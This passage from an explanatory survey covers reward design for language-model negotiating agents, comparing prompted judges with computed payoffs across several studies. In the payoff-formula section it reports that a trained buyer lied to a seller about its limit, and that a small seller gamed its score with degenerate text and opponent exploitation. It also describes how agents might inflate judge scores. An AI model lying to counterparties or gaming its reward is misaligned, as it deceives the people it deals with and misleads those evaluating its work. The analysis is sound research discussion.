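| Versatile | Alice asks for the book and the hat, and Bob asks for the hat. Alice asks for the book and two balls instead, and Bob agrees. | 2 | 7 |
| Push-over | Alice asks for the book and the balls. Bob asks for the book and the hat, and Alice agrees. | 3 | 10 |
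| Competitive | After the same two opening moves, Alice insists on the hat and the balls, and Bob agrees. | 10 | 3 |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly asks for the hat and one ball, and Bob asks for the hat each time. Alice then asks for the hat alone, and Bob disagrees. | 0 | 0 |

The push-over Alice and the competitive Alice never repeat a proposal here, so both also satisfy the formula for versatility. Their negotiations differ only from the third move on. REINFORCE gives every move in a negotiation the same credit, so the opening they share earns a reward in both cases.

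Bob is a fairly weak opponent. In the competitive round, he rejects an offer worth 7 points to him and then accepts one worth 3. Alice trains and negotiates only with him, so her style may depend on his weaknesses. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) identifies a related problem with partners that learn by imitation. They were so accommodating that an agent training against them failed to explore negotiations that end without a deal, so it never learned that the other side might walk away. The paper proposes training against partners with different personalities, including uncompromising ones. Bob does sometimes refuse, as the stubborn Alice's failed deals show, but Alice's success against him is weak evidence of how she would do against a person.

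### How many examples the baseline needed

Kwon and colleagues gave the baseline more labelled negotiations, half of them positive and half negative, until its labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's. This took hundreds more examples. Their plots run to 300 for versatile and stubborn, 400 for competitive and 500 for push-over. The numbers are larger for competitive and push-over, the two styles that depend on points, which fits the suspicion that the baseline was struggling to work out the scores.

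If a user needs a minute to read and label a negotiation, 300 labels take five hours and three labels take three minutes. When only the user can recognise the style, this saving is the study's best argument for a prompted reward. But each of the four styles in the experiment has a formula, so a program could have labelled any number of negotiations with no effort from the user.

The comparison also does not separate two advantages GPT-3 had over the learned reward model, its pretraining on a vast amount of text and the reasons it received. A learned reward model can share the first advantage if it is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the user's labels. The study did not include one, so its results for learned reward models apply only to small networks trained from scratch.

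### Changing the prompt

Users will word their prompts differently from the experimenters, so Kwon and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They tested only stubbornness, where GPT-3's original labelling accuracy was 0.97 and the baseline's was 0.58. They changed one part of the prompt at a time, trying three variants of each part.

| What changed | Variants | Average labelling accuracy |
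|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original prompt | 0.97 |
| The word "stubborn" | "Headstrong", "obstinate", "froward" | 0.91 |
| The example negotiations | Mixed labels, all positive, all negative | 0.93 |
| The reasons | A good set, a poor set, none | 0.79 |

Every variant beat the baseline. The results with new examples are the most surprising, because the three examples all had the same label and so showed no contrast between good and bad behaviour. GPT-3 did not need that contrast because the reasons still mentioned repeated proposals and the question still named the style. The labels seem to have added little.

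The reasons mattered most. If the good set did as well as the original prompt, the other two variants averaged only 0.70. This agrees with the Ultimatum Game, where removing the explanation from the single-example prompt lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. The drop was probably smaller here because the word "stubborn" also conveys the objective. The prompt with the rare word "froward", which means contrary, tests this only partly because it still included the reasons. A harder test would have removed both the reasons and the familiar word, leaving GPT-3 with only the labels.

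Stubbornness was also one of the easiest styles for GPT-3 to label. The study did not vary the prompt for versatility, the style GPT-3 labeled least accurately, so wording could matter more there.

### A smaller language model

Kwon and colleagues also replaced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion. GPT-2's labelling accuracy was 15 points lower on average, and the accuracy of agents trained with it was 49 points lower.

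| Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Prompted GPT-2 | about 0.75 | about 0.31 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.50 | 0.33 |

GPT-2 got three out of four labels right, much better than the baseline, but trained slightly worse agents. These agents were no better than an Alice who ignored her rewards. A developer who looked only at the labels would have expected them to be nearly as good as GPT-3's. Kwon and colleagues don't explain the gap. GPT-2 may have mostly given whichever answer was more common, as the baseline did for versatility, or its errors may have favoured particular ways of bargaining, which Alice then learned.

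*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) provides later evidence that model size matters for judging negotiations. It used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to score negotiation outcomes. The average error in the sign of the reward fell from 0.46 with the smaller model to 0.02 with the larger one in a fruit-trading game, and from 0.42 to 0.12 in a meeting-scheduling game. Most of the improvement came from negotiations that one side had rejected or that had stopped before a deal. For completed meeting deals, the larger model's error was higher (0.16 versus 0.05). Failed negotiations are common when an agent bargains hard, so a model that misjudges them would be a particular problem for a competitive or stubborn Alice.

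### Ten users judge their own agents

All the results so far depend on formulas the experimenters wrote. In a pilot study, Kwon and colleagues instead let ten people decide what a style meant.

Each person picked one of the four styles, without seeing its formula, or made up a new one. They looked at ten negotiations by an agent that had trained only to earn points, and chose three as examples. One had to show the style, one had to lack it, and the third could be either. They labeled each example "Yes" or "No" for whether it showed the style, and gave a short reason. Kwon and colleagues put these examples in the prompt and trained an agent. They trained a second agent for each person with the "Yes" and "No" labels swapped. Both agents took part in ten test negotiations, and the person rated how well each agent matched the style, from 1 to 5.

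Four people chose gentle styles such as polite, considerate or compromising, four chose tough ones such as ambitious or stubborn, and two chose versatile. The agents trained on the correct labels got an average rating of 3.72, and those trained on swapped labels got 1.56. Kwon and colleagues report p < 0.001, which means that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two kinds of agent were equally good. The result doesn't depend on counting every rating separately. Even if each person counts as one observation, with the spreads the study reports (1.2 and 1.05), the standard error of the difference is

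√((1.2² + 1.05²) / 10) = 0.50

and the difference of 2.16 is more than four times that.

The pilot shows that GPT-3's ratings depended on the labels, which the earlier experiments with random labels had put in doubt. Otherwise, both agents would have received similar ratings. The prompt-variation test suggested that GPT-3 did not need contrasting labels, but in the pilot its ratings matched the labels even when they conflicted with the ordinary meaning of the word.

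This comparison doesn't show that a prompted reward is better than any realistic alternative. The second agent was trained to do the opposite of what the user wanted, so it was bound to get low ratings if the method worked at all. Nobody rated an agent trained on a learned reward model, an agent trained only to earn points, or Alice after imitation training alone. If that last agent would have got a 3, the reward from GPT-3 added only 0.72. The participants also rated how well an agent matched a style, not whether they would want it to negotiate for them. Someone might give the stubborn Alice a 5 for style and still be unhappy about losing the deal.

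### Later tests with users' own labels

The closest later test with real users produced much weaker results. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) adapted the 2023 method to GPT-3.5 and compared the model's answers with the users' own labels. In the first of two experiments, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could hurt someone.

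The adapted method gave GPT-3.5 a few examples with the user's explanations. Blair and colleagues also tested a version with a dialogue, in which a language model guesses what the user cares about, suggests other considerations, and asks for a response. For comparison, they trained small networks on up to 30 labels from each person.

| Judge | Examples per person | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
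|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, adapted 2023 method | 4 in the first experiment, 6 in the second | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 with a dialogue | 4 in the first experiment, 6 in the second | 68% | 65% |
| Small network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |

The figures for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracies, so a judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%. At 59%, a judge is only 18 percentage points more likely to reward good behaviour than bad (2 × 0.59 − 1 = 0.18). By the rule of thumb from the discussion of wrong labels, an agent would need about 31 times as many episodes as with perfect labels, even if the errors followed no pattern. At 68%, it would need about eight times as many. These are only estimates, because Blair and colleagues did not train any agents.

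These tasks were harder than bargaining because GPT-3.5 had to read the orchard as a map made of text characters instead of reading a list of proposals, and because the users' objectives were more complicated. One participant judged respect only by whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven criteria, often with exceptions and priorities. Some participants changed their minds as they saw more cases. A formula like "never makes the same proposal twice" has none of these complications, so the 0.90 in the bargaining experiment probably overstates how well GPT-3 would have matched the judgements of actual users.

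The small networks needed five to seven times as many labels as GPT-3.5, but they equalled the adapted method in one experiment and beat it by 26 points in the other. Thirty labels took far less effort than the hundreds the bargaining baseline needed. Participants labelled 50 cases in about 12 to 14 minutes, while the dialogue took 16 to 18 minutes on average. A user with 15 minutes might therefore do as well by labelling cases as by explaining them, depending on the task.

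### The 35% improvement

According to the introduction to the 2023 study, agents trained with a language model are more accurate than those trained with the baseline "by an average of 35%". This is the average gain over the three tasks, in percentage points.

| Task | Prompted reward | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.90 | 0.67, supervised baseline | 23 points |
| Matrix games | 0.88 | 0.54, GPT-3 not told the objective | 34 points |
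| DealOrNoDeal | 0.80 | 0.33, supervised baseline | 47 points |

The average is 34.7. The phrase "the baseline" suggests a single opponent, but the matrix games had no learned reward model. Without them, the average of the remaining two figures, 23 and 47, is 35, which is the same after rounding.

The two remaining gains have different causes. In the Ultimatum Game, the gain came from an explanation that nearly stated the rule. In DealOrNoDeal, the baseline needed hundreds of examples to learn the task but had only three, while GPT-3 also had the reasons and the final points. The average gain of 35 points therefore describes these experiments accurately, but it is a poor estimate of what someone would gain by replacing a well-trained reward model with a prompt.

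### No reruns with later models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of any of the three tasks with a later language model. Researchers can no longer repeat the experiments exactly through OpenAI's service. *PSA*, a post on the company's developer forum, reproduces an email warning users that text-davinci-002, the model in the study, would be unavailable after January 4, 2024. A rerun with a newer model would be straightforward, though, because Kwon and colleagues released their prompts and training code for all three tasks, last updated in June 2023.

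Several later studies use the same games but give the language model a different job. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), the model bargained against 11 people in DealOrNoDeal. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) had a model generate examples of how people respond to offers in the Ultimatum Game, for an agent to imitate. The current version of *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes Ultimatum Games in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 play but don't provide rewards. Newer bargaining agents often don't use a judge, as in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), where a program computes the reward.

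The model calls cost too little to be an obstacle. Four styles, with three training runs per style and 250 negotiations per run, require 3,000 calls. At the price worked out earlier for a small current model, these cost about $1.35, or $7.50 if the model reasons before each answer.

A current model would probably label the four styles almost perfectly, since it only has to spot a repeated proposal or compare two numbers. Agents trained with its labels should then do about as well as those trained on the true reward, at around 0.84. A rerun would be more informative if it used the pilot's design, in which users choose the styles and provide the labels, and had the same users also rate an agent trained on a learned reward model.

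## Later bargaining agents: judged rewards and computed payoffs

In the 2023 study, the language model only judged Alice's negotiations. More recent studies train a language model to bargain. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next message, and training changes the model's own weights.

Some researchers still reward bargaining agents by asking a language model to judge the conversation. Others use a computed payoff, where a program calculates what the final deal is worth to the agent.

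The main studies of both kinds use the same learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same situation, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely. If all four earn 0.4, the agent learns nothing from them, so a useful reward has to score the agent's possible actions in the same situation differently.

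### Credit for each message

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in Sotopia, a collection of role-played social situations in which two characters each have a private goal. In one, Naomi tries to persuade Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. In another, a member of a support group wants to advise someone with social anxiety without overwhelming them. No obvious formula measures success at such goals, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the finished conversation and gives a score, G, from 0 to 10 for how far the character achieved its goal.

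GPT-4o then rereads the conversation and rates how important each of the agent's messages was to the outcome, from 0 to 3. Dividing by 3 gives the credit A, and the reward for a message is

r = G × A

Suppose Alice's goal is to leave with the hat, and she gets it, so that G is 9.

| Alice's message | Importance | A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks Bob what he would use the items for | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
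| She offers him the book and all three balls for the hat | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| She thanks him after he agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob had refused and G had been 2, the same ratings would have given rewards of 0.67, 2 and 0. A good message in a failed conversation still earns more than an empty one, but less than it would have if the conversation had succeeded. The credits don't have to add up to 1, so two decisive messages can both earn the full score.

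Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure for how much the conversation improved the relationship and how much the agent learned from it. They rescaled each of the three rewards to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Suppose Alice's offer gets 0.9 for the goal, 0.6 for the relationship and 0.3 for knowledge, while her opening question gets 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both messages then earn 0.6, although the question did little to help her win the hat.

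The rescaling subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range, but the published formula does not specify whether the lowest reward and range come from one conversation or from the whole dataset. If they come from one conversation, G would cancel out, and the agent would get the same rewards whether it succeeded or failed. For example, rewards of 3, 9 and 0 would become 0.33, 1 and 0, and so would rewards of 0.67, 2 and 0.

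GPT-4o can rate a message only when given the outcome of the conversation, but training the agent requires a reward as soon as it tries out a new message. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on GPT-4o's ratings. Its input is the conversation up to and including the message, and it learns to predict the reward by minimizing the squared error. This is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's output, and it removes the need for GPT-4o while the agent trains. The agent and the reward model both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The agent first learned to imitate conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself, then trained with GRPO on one message at a time.

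### Scores and ablations

With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent averaged a goal score of 7.17 on the 14 hardest situations and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the agent's place. The agent's score on the hard set was the highest in the main comparison, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and EPO, a rival training method (8.41), scored slightly higher on the full set.

The ablations used a different partner, the model that had only imitated GPT-4o. They show how much depends on dividing the credit well.

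| How the agent trained | Goal score, hard set |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every message gets G | 5.61 |
| One message gets all of G | 6.64 |
| Messages get shares of G that add up to G | 6.74 |
| Each message gets G × A | 7.21 |
| G × A, averaged with relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every message in a conversation the same score left the agent worse than it was without any reinforcement learning. This may be because GRPO compares 16 alternative messages that the agent writes at the same point in a conversation. A reward model trained on whole-conversation scores can predict those scores fairly well from the situation alone, so it would give all 16 messages almost the same reward, and the remaining differences would be mostly noise.

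Hindsight was just as important. When GPT-4o rated each message without seeing the rest of the conversation, the final score was 6.69, compared with 7.81 when it could see all of it.

The benefit of the two extra qualities is less certain. Yu and colleagues state that the weights given to the three qualities have little effect, but in their tests, doubling any one weight lowered the score from 7.81 with equal weights to between 7.05 and 7.41. Rewarding the goal alone gave 7.21, so most of the advantage disappeared. Adding a fourth quality, believability, gave 6.30, below the imitation model's score. Equal weights may be best, or the 7.81 may be partly due to a lucky training run. In another test, the imitation model wrote several messages and a reward model picked the best. The three-quality reward model raised the score by only 0.09, while the one trained on shares of G raised it by 0.44.

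Training on the extra qualities also made the agent worse at keeping secrets. Sotopia scores this from −10 for leaking critical secrets to 0 for leaking none. On the full set, the agent trained on the goal alone averaged −0.06, and the agent trained on all three qualities averaged −0.61. When the three qualities were weighted unequally, the average fell as low as −1.31. The reward covered gaining information but not protecting it.

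### Can GPT-4o confirm its own reward?

GPT-4o wrote the conversations that the agent imitated, scored their outcomes, divided the credit among the messages, and graded the final test. If GPT-4o's judgments of negotiation are wrong, the agent will learn the same errors and score well for making them.

Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by changing the partner and the grader. The agent beat the imitation model with all five partners, by margins ranging from 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.48 with GPT-4o. They also had five language models and a group of people compare the agent trained on the goal alone with the one trained on all three qualities.

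| Grader | Goal only | All three qualities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The five models' ratings agree with one another, while people hardly see a difference. The improvement therefore isn't a quirk of GPT-4o, but it could be something that language models in general rate more highly than people do, such as length. The agent trained on all three qualities averaged 77 words per message, compared with 52 for the one trained on the goal alone and 37 for the imitation model. Yu and colleagues count the longer messages as a good sign because they show that the agent hasn't collapsed into stock replies, but a grader that favours fuller answers would also lead the agent to write more.

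The human evaluation is too small to settle this. Four annotators from the research team rated 28 conversations for each system, without knowing which system was which. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two systems is

2 × √(2/28) = 0.53

A true difference of 0.60 could therefore easily show up as 0.09. The same uncertainty applies to the more encouraging result, that people rated the agent 0.48 points higher than Sotopia-π, an earlier method. GPT-4o rated it 0.97 points higher.

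Human ratings supported GPT-4o's division of credit. In 20 conversations, its ratings of individual messages correlated with those of four annotators at 0.64 to 0.77, not far below the annotators' correlations with one another (0.72 to 0.93).

A benchmark scored by a language model can confirm that training taught the agent to do what such models reward, and that the agent can do it with new partners, but not that people would be more satisfied with the agent. Confirming that would require several hundred conversations instead of 28.

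### Judges with narrower questions

*Learning to Negotiate*, a paper from March 2026, gives a language model judge the narrower task of deciding whether the two sides reached agreement. This depends more on reading comprehension than on taste, and two people reading the same transcript would usually give the same answer. Mistakes would still matter, because an agent rewarded for agreement could learn to write messages that only sound like agreement.

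*GTAlign* also uses its judge for a narrow task, marking explanations of payoff tables. A program could check which outcome the model picked but would have difficulty assessing an argument in prose.

### Making a deal readable by a program

The alternative to a judge is to restrict how agents make offers. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* to address what they call the measurement problem. If a buyer writes "people usually pay about $40 for these", a program can't tell whether that is an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. So the agents in their simulator send messages in free text but make, accept and reject offers through separate commands. A program can then work out the result of every negotiation without reading the messages.

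Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models of the time. The buyer and seller each had a private price limit, and the surplus was the gap between the two limits. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47.2% as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and conceded steadily. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It took the smallest share, 24.3%, and had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%.

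That last result is a warning about judges. Most people would expect an accommodating buyer at least to reach agreement more often. A judge with the same expectation would reward each early concession and train a buyer that gets worse prices without closing more deals. (The evidence is only a pattern across five models, so it doesn't prove that conceding caused the failures.)

### Three computed payoffs

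The simplest formula belongs to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer with 30 billion weights on 802 products from Amazon price histories. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Suppose a buyer can spend $56 on a product that costs the seller $20. Buying it for $30 earns the buyer a reward of 26/36, or about 0.72. Buying it for $56 earns 0, the same as walking away. Offering more than $56 ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

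When the seller's cost C is above the buyer's budget B, the buyer should walk away. Any deal in this case gets a reward of exactly −1, although Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as graded from −1 to 0. The seller never accepts a price P below C, so P − B is at least C − B and their formula gives −1 or lower, which they then cut off at −1. This penalty is enough to teach the buyer to refuse, though it doesn't distinguish a slightly bad deal from a terrible one.

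The buyer's strategy changed several times over 60 rounds of training. It first made much lower opening offers, which soon caused so many deadlocks that the share of completed deals fell. It then raised its offers a little. Later it lowered them again, but by then it was persuasive enough to close about 90% of the possible deals.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer had an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high. Both closed about 92% of deals, but the trained buyer kept 84% of the surplus in them and GPT-5.4 kept 44%. The seller in this test was the same model the buyer had trained against, which probably helped. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 got as a buyer.

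Bergemann and colleagues got more mixed results. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, first by imitation and then with GRPO against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate again but lost some of the surplus. They attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish sensible refusals from irrational acceptances. One remedy they suggest is an explicit penalty for breaking one's own price limit. Liu's team used such a penalty, and their trained buyer went over budget in only 0.1% of negotiations, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to credit the penalty alone.

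The third study, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, by Tabacof and Joglekar, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. In a car sale, these include the price, the interior and a service plan. Each side has private weights that say how much it cares about each term. A program adds up the seller's weighted terms and rescales the total, so that U is 0 for the seller's worst possible contract and 1 for its best. The reward is

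r = (U if they agree, −0.3 if they don't) − 0.05m − 0.05d

Here m is the share of the seller's turns that the program couldn't parse. The last term discourages stalling because d is 0 up to the ninth round and rises to 1 at the twelfth and last. A contract worth 0.60 earns 0.60 if the seller closes it in round eight and 0.55 in round twelve. The penalty for failing to agree by the end is 0.35.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 against two GPT models. They tested every version on the same 1,152 negotiations, which covered nine kinds of deal, with 64 sets of private weights for each kind and two buyers that were new to the sellers. At first they used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, for every size. Then they tried tripling it.

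| Weights in the seller | Score before training | Gain at the shared rate | Score at the tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

The scores leave out the small penalties. The 12-billion-parameter model was level with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra before training and beat both afterward; as sellers, those two scored 0.515 and 0.504. The table isn't good evidence of how the benefit of training depends on model size. Larger models seemed to learn more at the shared rate, but the smallest model barely changed at that rate and clearly improved when the rate was tripled. Each version was also trained only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture.

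### The argument against judging each move

Tabacof and Joglekar kept a judge out of the reward because they didn't want to score individual turns. Scoring turns requires either a judge or a rule about how to concede, and both would build in assumptions about the strategy the agent is supposed to discover for itself. In their tests, the larger seller models learned to open by naming most of the contract terms at once, which the untrained versions rarely did. A judge that favored building rapport first might have discouraged this.

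Their objection applies to judging moves during the negotiation. A judge that scored only the finished contract would leave the agent free to find its own strategy, just as the formula does.

The contract study's result is compatible with those from Sotopia, where scoring individual messages helped a great deal and giving every message the score for the whole conversation did harm. The two studies use GRPO differently. In the contract study, the seller plays out eight complete negotiations from the same starting point, and GRPO compares their results. If one earns 0.7 and the others earn about 0.5, the whole of the better negotiation becomes more likely. In Sotopia, the agent compares single messages without seeing their consequences, so it depends on the reward model to predict which ones will turn out well. The poor score for uniform credit in Sotopia is therefore weak evidence against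 per-episode rewards in general.

### What a payoff formula leaves out

A program can compute the reward by subtracting the price from the budget, which avoids errors of interpretation, but the agent can still earn that reward in ways its user would dislike.

In one negotiation described by Liu and colleagues, the trained buyer has $56 to spend and gets the product for $30 after telling the seller, "$30? I can go no higher." The claim is false, but the buyer still earns a high reward because the formula includes only prices. Some users would call this ordinary haggling, while others would not want an agent to lie for them. The same buyer also did well against a seller that the researchers had told to beg desperately for a higher price, though whether such firmness is admirable depends on who is selling. Its reward was 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4.

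In the contract study, the smallest seller improved its score by 0.050 at ten times the shared learning rate, more than the 0.037 it gained at triple the rate. But 91.6% of its turns contained stray fragments of computer code, and over half of them began with "I appreciate". It also sent buyers unfilled template text, such as "[mention your specialty]". Any judge reading the transcripts would have noticed these problems. The formula penalizes turns that the program can't parse, but the penalty applied to only about 3% of turns and barely lowered the score.

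That seller improved against only one of the two test buyers. It scored 0.112 higher than the untrained version against GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same family as the buyers it trained with, and 0.012 lower against Claude Sonnet 5. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a computed reward is still a proxy, because the agent can learn to exploit its particular opponents. Liu's team guarded against a cruder form of exploitation with a program that blocked any reply in which the seller went below its own cost. Otherwise, the buyer could have earned rewards from the seller's arithmetic mistakes.

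One side's payoff also doesn't measure how the other side fares. At the shared learning rate, the buyers' losses came to about 90% of what the two larger sellers gained, so training mostly moved value from buyers to sellers. A user who hopes for repeat business might want a different formula, such as one that also counts the buyer's payoff.

The payoff for ending without a deal also depends on what the user wants. The contract seller loses 0.3 if there is no deal, so it should accept even the worst possible contract. Liu's buyer gets 0, so it can walk away without a penalty. Either payoff could be right for some users, but the programmer can't calculate which kind of user the agent is working for.

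### Money, manners and mixtures

The case for a computed payoff is strong when the outcome is money or points. It doesn't give higher scores for longer messages, and a judge estimating the same number could only add errors. The setup does need care. An early version of the contract test had faults, including one that hid the seller's prose from the buyer, and fixing them changed some scores by up to 0.4, several times the largest gain from training. But such faults are easier to list than a judge's mistakes, and a programmer has to fix each one only once.

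Courtesy and the state of a relationship can't be calculated by subtraction, as the payoff from a price negotiation can. A program could count apologies or insults, but an agent could score well with apologies that nobody would believe. Most of the goals in Sotopia have the same problem. Liu and colleagues reject judges as subjective, which is fair for price bargaining, but these goals are themselves subjective. For them, the realistic alternatives to a prompted judge are human ratings or a reward model trained on those ratings.

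Many users want both a good price and decent manners, so an obvious design is to add the two:

reward = U + λc

where c is a judge's courtesy score from 0 to 1 and λ (lambda) is its weight. With λ = 0.1, an agent that completely fools the judge gains at most 0.1, which limits the damage from false positives. However, 0.1 is more than any of the sellers in the table gained from training, at either learning rate. An agent might well find it easier to collect the courtesy points than to negotiate better. A lower weight would reduce that temptation and would also make real courtesy hardly worth the effort.

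Yu and colleagues used a judge, the other three studies used computed payoffs, and none trained the same agent both ways, so which method produces the better bargaining agent is still open. Their scores can't be compared directly either, because 7.17 out of 10 is a rating from GPT-4o and 0.62 is a share of a contract's value.

The closest comparison is the 2023 bargaining task, where Alice performed almost as well when trained on GPT-3's labels as when trained on the formulas, but she could only choose among a few fixed moves. An agent that writes its own messages has many more ways to get a high score from a judge. Testing this would require three versions of one seller: one trained on the computed payoff, one on a judge's estimate of that payoff, and one on a mixture of payoff and courtesy. A program could score the contracts, and people who had negotiated with each version could rate its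 courtesy.

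## Prompted and learned rewards compared in larger tasks

The bargaining studies don't establish how a prompted reward compares with a well-trained reward model. Researchers have tested this more directly with video games, simulated robots and language models. In the game and robot studies, they usually train the reward model on a language model's answers rather than people's, so the comparison is between asking a language model for the reward itself and asking the same model for data to train a reward model.

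### Four kinds of reward in four environments

The main early comparison is the 2024 study by Klissarov and colleagues. They tested direct scores from 0 to 5, preferences that train a reward model, reward code, and embedding similarity in four environments:

- MiniWob consists of small web pages on which an agent clicks and types. The study used five of the hardest tasks.
- Wordle is a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured clues.
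- NetHack is a dungeon game with long, randomly generated levels, much of which the player can't see.
- MetaWorld simulates a robot arm, which had to open a drawer, push a ball into a goal or sweep an object into a hole.

Llama 3 supplied the rewards in the three text environments, and PaliGemma, a small model that takes images as input, supplied them for the robot arm. The agents received no rewards from the environments' own reward functions. Each result is an average over ten training runs with different random seeds.

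Only the preference-based rewards worked in all four environments. Direct scores came close to them in MiniWob, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell far behind in NetHack. The success of reward code seemed to depend on whether a program had suitable variables to read, and embedding similarity did worst overall. Preferences also held up against reward functions designed by people, with an average score of 89.9 compared with 86.3. (For the robot arm, this average uses a version of PaliGemma with extra training.)

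Judging was easier than acting for the language models. Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model, choose the actions. It matched the preference-trained agents only in MiniWob. One likely reason is that language models were poor at predicting the results of actions. When asked to predict the next observation, a model was right 65% of the time in MiniWob, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model that judges doesn't need to make that prediction, because it is shown what has already happened.

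The comparison may be biased towards preference-based rewards. Klissarov and colleagues did no tuning and took the learning settings for each environment from earlier work. The NetHack settings came from *Motif* (2023), a system that Klissarov and others had built specifically for preference-based rewards.

### Why direct scores fell behind in long games

Klissarov and colleagues observe that the gap was wider on harder, more open-ended tasks, but they don't isolate the cause. One plausible cause is the stalling problem that comes with scoring every step. Small rewards for unimportant moments add up, and a longer game has more of them. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for each uneventful moment. In a web task with four such moments and a final success worth 5 points, the agent earns 9 points, more than half of them for succeeding. In a game of 5,000 steps with 50 important moments worth 4 points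 each, it earns 200 points for progress and 4,950 for uneventful moments.

Direct scoring also requires the language model to use its scale consistently over thousands of answers. NetHack describes events in short messages, and "It's solid stone" has no obvious value between 0 and 5. Comparing two messages is easier. In an example from *Motif*, a language model preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", because stairs lead deeper into the dungeon. It rated "It's solid stone" and an empty message as a tie. The reward model then fits all such answers at once, so an occasional odd answer has little effect.

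Comparisons alone don't stop small rewards from adding up, since the reward model still gives every dull message some number. *Motif* dealt with this separately, by setting rewards below a cut-off to zero and dividing the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the observation has appeared in the episode. A second sighting therefore earns 1/8 of the original reward and a third earns 1/27. However often the agent repeats an observation, its total from it stays below

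1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.2

times the first reward. If the direct scores in NetHack didn't get the same treatment, that alone could explain much of the gap.

The effect of episode length is also hard to separate from that of difficulty. NetHack has longer episodes than MiniWob, but also more varied situations and more hidden information. Testing the effect of length would require short and long versions of the same task.

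### Where distilled preferences failed

In the sweeping task, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues traced this to the model's poor understanding of the images. Its perplexity on correct captions was 16, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options for each token. They then fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 100 images with captions from GPT-4o. The agents' success rate rose substantially, and the model lost little of its general ability, but this method requires fine-tuning the model rather than only prompting it.

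Sometimes a better prompt is enough to correct the rewards. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the rewards from Llama 3's preferences no longer tracked how good a position was. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed this, but the remedy works only when somebody can write down the missing knowledge.

The most serious failure occurred in NetHack, when the researchers replaced the division by N³ with an instruction to the language model to prefer the less repetitive of two sequences. This worked about as well as counting if the model supplied new preferences while the agent trained. When all the preferences came from recordings made beforehand, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's policy kept changing until its behaviour no longer resembled the recordings. Performance was equally poor when the reward model received only the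 current observation, which can't show whether the agent is repeating itself.

A fixed set of recordings isn't always fatal. *Motif* used one and its agents learned well, but it had the count to limit repetition.

### Labelling while the agent trains

Collecting recordings in advance is also difficult in practice, because useful recordings have to include some progress, which usually takes an agent that already has a decent reward. *Motif* got its recordings from an agent trained on NetHack's own score, which took another billion game steps.

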